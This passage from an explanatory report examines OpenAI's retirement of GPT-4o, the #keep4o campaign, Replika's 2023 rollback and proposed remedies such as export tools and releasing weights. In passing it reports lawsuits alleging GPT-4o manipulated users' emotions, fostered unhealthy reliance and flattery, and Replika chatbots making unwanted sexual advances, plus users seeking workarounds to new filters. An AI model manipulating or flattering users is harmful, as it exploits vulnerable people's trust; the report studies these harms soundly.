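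OpenAI may also find it harder to see what people share. A published GPT is a single item that others can report. Once its instructions are posted on a forum, hundreds of people can keep slightly different copies, and nobody can correct or withdraw them all.

### What remains after retirement

Retiring a model is the only safeguard on the list that a user's text cannot affect. It doesn't involve judging individual conversations, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense. But it takes the model away from people who used it harmlessly as well as from those it harmed, and it applies only to the service that retires the model.

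#### GPT-4o in the API

GPT-4o remained available to developers long after it left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

| Version in the API | Access ends |
|---|---|
| The version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o | 17 February 2026 |
| The original snapshot from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| The later dated text snapshots | Still available in October 2026 |
| The audio and real-time versions | 20 January 2027 |

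量子位 reports that the later snapshots were still available in October 2026. It also reports that a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba had a live video conversation with GPT-4o early that month, nearly eight months after the model was retired from ChatGPT. But for people who wanted the version they had used in 2025, the API was useful for only four days after that retirement. The dated text snapshots are older than that version.

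OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, but it reserves the right to act faster if there are safety or compliance concerns. It did not remove all of GPT-4o's snapshots quickly, which fits its explanation that it retired the model from ChatGPT because few people used it. If GPT-4o's behaviour was dangerous, however, it remained available through the API for at least another eight months.

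Using the API takes more effort than opening ChatGPT. The user needs an application to hold the conversation and has to pay for the text that the model processes, including the earlier messages sent again with each new one. With a persona file of 5,000 tokens and a conversation of 100 exchanges of 300 tokens each, the model processes about two million tokens of input. The file accounts for 500,000 of these and the growing conversation for most of the rest. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per million tokens, this would cost about $5, before any discount for repeated text and excluding the cost of the replies.

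The recommended replacements can disappear too. When OpenAI removed the version that tracked ChatGPT, it suggested a GPT-5.1 chat model instead, then shut that model down five months later, in July 2026. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, but this is unlikely to be practical for an individual.

The API also offered fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own examples. Unlike a persona file, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it could in principle copy a voice more thoroughly. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

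#### Other companies' services

OpenAI's competitors set their own rules and retirement policies. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continued to let paying users talk to the model.

Wu argues that users may lack a workable alternative even when other models exist, because habits built up over months may not transfer. Wu also cites earlier research which found that people can become locked into a service when they cannot take their data with them. Persona files and porting guides reduce this problem by giving users a homemade way to carry a companion's character and history to a competitor, though the move takes hours of work and loses some of the old voice. Whether the companion becomes safer or less safe depends on the model they choose.

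#### Models on the user's own computer

A local model runs on the user's own machine, from the user's own copy of the weights. OpenAI itself released two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which handle only text. The numbers in their names are their approximate sizes in billions of weights. If each weight takes four bits, the smaller model needs about 10 gigabytes of memory and the larger about 60, plus room for the conversation. A good home computer can hold the smaller model, but the larger one needs much more expensive equipment.

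No company can retire that copy, change its default tone overnight or send its conversations to another model. The user also controls the system prompt and can train the model further. The developer's only remaining safeguards are those it trained into the weights, and the user can change those too. This permanence is a strong attraction for someone afraid of losing a companion again.

The main drawback for users who run a companion on their own computer is lower quality, because a model small enough for a home computer is usually less capable than the ones behind ChatGPT. They also cannot run GPT-4o itself, since OpenAI has not released its weights despite requests from users. A local companion is therefore another imitation of GPT-4o, though no company can withdraw it.

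#### How much of a safety improvement moves with the users

When people leave, a company that measures only its remaining users can overestimate how much harm it has prevented. Suppose 1,000 people want the old behaviour, and the old model gave harmful replies in 40% of test conversations while the new one does so in 10%. If 700 people stay and 300 move to a service where the rate is still 40%, the average for the whole group is 19%, so 70% of the reduction remains. If the rate on the other service is 60%, the average is 25% and only half the reduction remains. If the other service has a rate below 40%, more than 70% of the reduction remains. In every case, the company would still measure 10% among the people who stayed.

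## The dispute over keeping old behaviour available

When a company retires a model, some of the people it hoped to protect move to services it does not control. Some users, developers and researchers conclude that companies should keep old models available, some think a harmful model should be withdrawn quickly, and others object mainly to how suddenly companies make such changes.

### What the #keep4o campaign wanted

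The hashtag #keep4o spread on X in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. Campaigners argued that people had built work and relationships around a particular model and should have a choice about losing it. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the final retirement, accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice".

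Wu makes a fuller case for continuity. People spend months learning how a model behaves, so a replacement that performs better on average can still leave some of them worse off. Large organisations can often protect themselves through contracts, but individuals usually have no say in the decision to replace a model.

The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* asks for recognition that GPT-4o served neurodivergent users as assistive technology under American disability law, which is a stronger claim than that users preferred its tone. To support it, campaigners would need to show that newer models with suitable instructions do not serve these users as well as GPT-4o did.

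Two studies examined what people posted under the hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered the first protest, using 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% of all posts expressed relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Another 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories. About two-thirds of the posts that fitted at least one category expressed attachment.

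Lai also used word lists to look for a link between loss of choice and demands for rights. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Language about grief showed no such pattern. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private disappointment into a protest about fairness. However, only 31 posts used the coercive words, and someone who already sees a change as a violation of their rights may be more likely to call it forced.

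Wu's study is much larger and runs until March 2026, after the final retirement. It began with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Wu excluded those too vague to interpret, leaving 57,419. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, then sorted these into Wu's categories. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it.

| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
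|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

A post could have two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Only 2.32% of the 57,419 posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or using the API. Complaints that nothing could replace GPT-4o were nearly five times as common, at 11% of all the posts. The 28% figure is their share of a smaller group.

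Most campaigners seem to have wanted the model itself, not a copy. Lai quotes a user who wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A persona file cannot preserve the companion for someone who believes this, which may be why Lai found few accounts of users moving elsewhere.

The hashtag asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, so people content with a copy had little reason to post under it. Such people are easier to find on forums like the one in the Toronto study, where members exchanged advice on moving and restoring companions. Hashtag posts also overrepresent the most active campaigners. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each on average. Neither study shows what most GPT-4o users thought. Wu had also not finished the accuracy checks, which had covered only the coding of reasons in 200 posts.

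### The case for letting the model go

Wu notes that in August 2025 OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If a model fosters that kind of reliance, the people who protest hardest may be those it has harmed most, so their wish to keep it is weak evidence that keeping it would be good for them. The member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o poorly aligned also hoped it would die soon.

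Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, according to 量子位, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. On this view, a company that knows of such a danger should not wait for its most attached users to agree to a change.

Users' attachment to a chatbot can support arguments both for and against keeping its old behaviour available. Techzine reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a "heartbreaking" explanation for this attachment: some users said that nobody had ever supported them before. Such people may be especially likely to depend on a chatbot, but they also lose the most when it is withdrawn.

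Treating every protest as a symptom of dependence would also be circular, because no objection could then count in the model's favour. Developers need evidence from outside the dispute. For GPT-4o, the evidence of missed crises is stronger than the evidence about dependence, since Keeman and Keeman found that its default replies kept a suitable distance from users about as well as its successors' did. OpenAI gave low use, not reliance, as its reason for the final retirement.

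### How Replika reversed a change

Replika is a companion app whose paying users could once engage in sexual role-play with their chatbots. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

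The feature had already drawn complaints in 2021. Motherboard reported that some users said their chatbots made unwanted sexual advances, and that some reviewers said this happened even though they had told the app they were under age. Eugenia Kuyda, the company's chief executive, said the company could not yet make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone", The Decoder reported.

After the change, the chatbots responded to sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man whose chatbot companion of three years, which he had "married" in the app, suddenly began to rebuff him. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

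Seven weeks later, Replika partly reversed the restriction. Anyone who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version, although Business Insider (2023) quoted Kuyda as saying that the app would not support erotic content in future. Users who were already attached could therefore avoid the restriction, which still applied to newcomers. If children had opened accounts before February, the compromise could have restored erotic content for them too, unless the new age checks identified them.

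De Freitas and his co-authors measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit.

| Posts on Reddit | January to 2 February 2023 | Rest of February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The removal of erotic role-play from Replika is the most likely cause of the rise in the share of negative posts, since there was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The posts cannot show how many users suffered, because upset people post more and a crisis attracts new members.

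The researchers then tested whether the option to return to the old version reduces mourning. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. When the companion turned cold, the average was 51 without the option and 39 with it, so the option reduced the imagined mourning but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, the average was 8 without the option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

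### Whether sudden restrictions help

Some researchers accept the need for restrictions but doubt that sudden ones protect users who are attached to a chatbot. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues call Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

They also found that people's responses depended on what they thought had changed. Users who blamed the company often believed their companion was still intact behind the restrictions, and asked how to get around them. Those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept the loss. De Freitas and colleagues similarly found workarounds for the new filters in posts made after Replika's update.

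Users may be more likely to resist a restriction they can see, such as a sudden switch to another model. A gradual change might provoke fewer workarounds, but users would know less about what the company had done, and one of their main complaints about routing was that it was concealed.

### Attachment as an obstacle to safety

Naito argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) that developers have limited time to correct a model's behaviour. Once many users see the model as a companion, they will experience even a safety improvement as a loss, and the company may keep an unsafe version to avoid a backlash.

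Naito collected 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's withdrawal in August 2025. Of the 74 in Japanese, 78% expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 in English. Naito attributes the difference to culture, though the two groups may also have used the platforms differently. The posts show that people were describing the change as a personal loss within two days, but they do not show whether attachment prevents later safety changes.

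OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days but retired it about six months later, which suggests that users' attachment delays a change more than it prevents one. Replika's reversal is better evidence that attachment can keep old behaviour available.

Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, using signs such as sustained daily use, and introducing changes in stages. Early measurement would help most, because a company could correct a model before people came to depend on it. But the company could also use the same figures to identify the users least likely to cancel their subscriptions, which would give it a commercial reason not to reduce their attachment.

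### What the proposed remedies would do

A remedy can both reduce people's need for workarounds and protect them from the original harm, but several of the proposals sacrifice one for the other.

| Remedy | Need for workarounds | Original safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Less hurried, but much the same | Delayed |
| Export tools | Easier to meet | Depends on the next model |
| Adjustable warmth | Lower for people who miss only the tone | Mostly kept, if warmth does not bring agreement with it |
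| Continued access for adults | Much lower | Mostly lost for those who use the old model |
| Designed endings | Possibly lower, but untested | Kept |
| Release of the weights | Much lower for people who can run or rent the model | Beyond the developer's control |

#### Notice and export tools

Longer notice would let people copy their files and compare the old and new models while both were available, though they would still miss the old one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement, in which these workspaces can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. A longer overlap adds little safety risk when a company retires a model because few people use it, but if the model is harmful, every extra month prolongs the harm and may deepen users' attachment.

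Lai proposes archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to another. An official export tool could collect a persona's instructions, sample replies and history in one file. This would save users much of the work in Rob's guide, though they would still have to recreate the persona. The tool would be safer if it kept the chatbot's corrections as well as the user's beliefs.

#### Adjustable warmth

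OpenAI's existing controls offer part of this remedy. They suit people who miss a friendly voice, and OpenAI can test each setting for sycophancy before releasing it, which it cannot do for every persona file.

However, few campaigners would be satisfied with a warmth setting alone. In Wu's study, 7,002 posts cited the style or quality of GPT-4o's replies, but only 749 of them, about 11%, gave no other reason. The reason most often given alongside it was trust or an ongoing relationship, which a setting cannot provide.

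#### Continued access for adults

In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or to sell access as a "Legacy Tier" with a daily limit. In support, it cited 61,846 analysed posts, the same number as in Wu's study, so both probably use the same dataset.

The best argument for keeping the old behaviour available is that adults are entitled to accept risks to themselves, and that many used the model without harm. Access would also remove most of the need for imitations. But it would return the old behaviour to the people who were most attached to it, and paying for access doesn't show that someone can use it safely. Age checks and daily limits would reduce exposure but wouldn't improve the replies.

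Supporters can answer that people will otherwise leave for something worse. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 users left when a model with a 40% rate of harmful replies was replaced by one with a 10% rate. Even if every reply on their new service were harmful, the average rate for all 1,000 users would be 37%, still below 40%. If 900 left, the average would exceed 40% once the new service's rate was above about 43%. On these figures, the argument holds only if more than a third of users leave, and the fewer who leave, the worse their new service has to be. The calculation doesn't include the distress caused by the withdrawal itself.

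#### Designed endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companion apps plan for the end of a relationship from the start. Their prototype shows the companion as a cloud, which forms and later disperses. When a user has made progress in real life, perhaps by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship. The companion says goodbye, users take part in a shared ritual, and the app lists what they have achieved with other people.

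The idea is based on the finding that people who ended a relationship themselves seemed better able to move on. But they may already have been more ready to leave, and the study's summary table lists repeated attempts to repair the relationship as common even after these endings. The researchers offer the designs as a starting point and have not tested them.

If a clear ending helped people stop searching for the old companion, it would reduce workarounds without restoring the risk. Such an ending would be harder to add to a general assistant that people had come to treat as a partner without expecting it to end. A farewell can also go badly. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, and this became one of the grievances in the dispute.

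#### Releasing the weights

On 7 October 2026, the campaigner BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive. According to 量子位, the proposal covers only the finished model, not the training data or methods. An earlier petition, *Save GPT-4o*, was for a licence limited to non-commercial research.

Fewer people have supported releasing GPT-4o's weights than keeping the model in ChatGPT. By 11 October, 量子位 had counted 472 signatures on a petition for the weights and 23,930 on one to keep the model in ChatGPT, though the second petition had been open for much longer.

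Releasing the weights would give people the original model instead of an imitation. Most people could not run it at home. *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that the model has between 200 and 500 billion weights, which would fill 100 to 250 gigabytes of memory at four bits each. Many would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could set its own rules and prices.

If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, it would lose every safeguard outside them, including its age limits, and others could retrain the model. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI was examining whether third parties might retrain an open model for hostile purposes. With GPT-4o, a more likely problem is that someone would make it more flattering and sell it as a companion.

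In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It cited OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, which rated the model as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But those ratings do not cover emotional dependence, and they predate the requested version by seven months. Adele Lopez suspected that the update of 27 March 2025 helped produce the Spiral Persona.

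OpenAI does not oppose open weights in general. It has released open models, and in July 2026 it signed an industry letter against "premature restrictions" on such models (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). Opinion inside the company may vary, since Dean Ball, a recent hire, that same month called open development a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", according to Dellinger's *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026).

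The coalition also made a smaller request, that OpenAI promise not to delete GPT-4o. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October 2026. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. Preserving GPT-4o's weights privately would not help anyone who misses the model now, but it would keep the original available for research, including a blind comparison with the copies.
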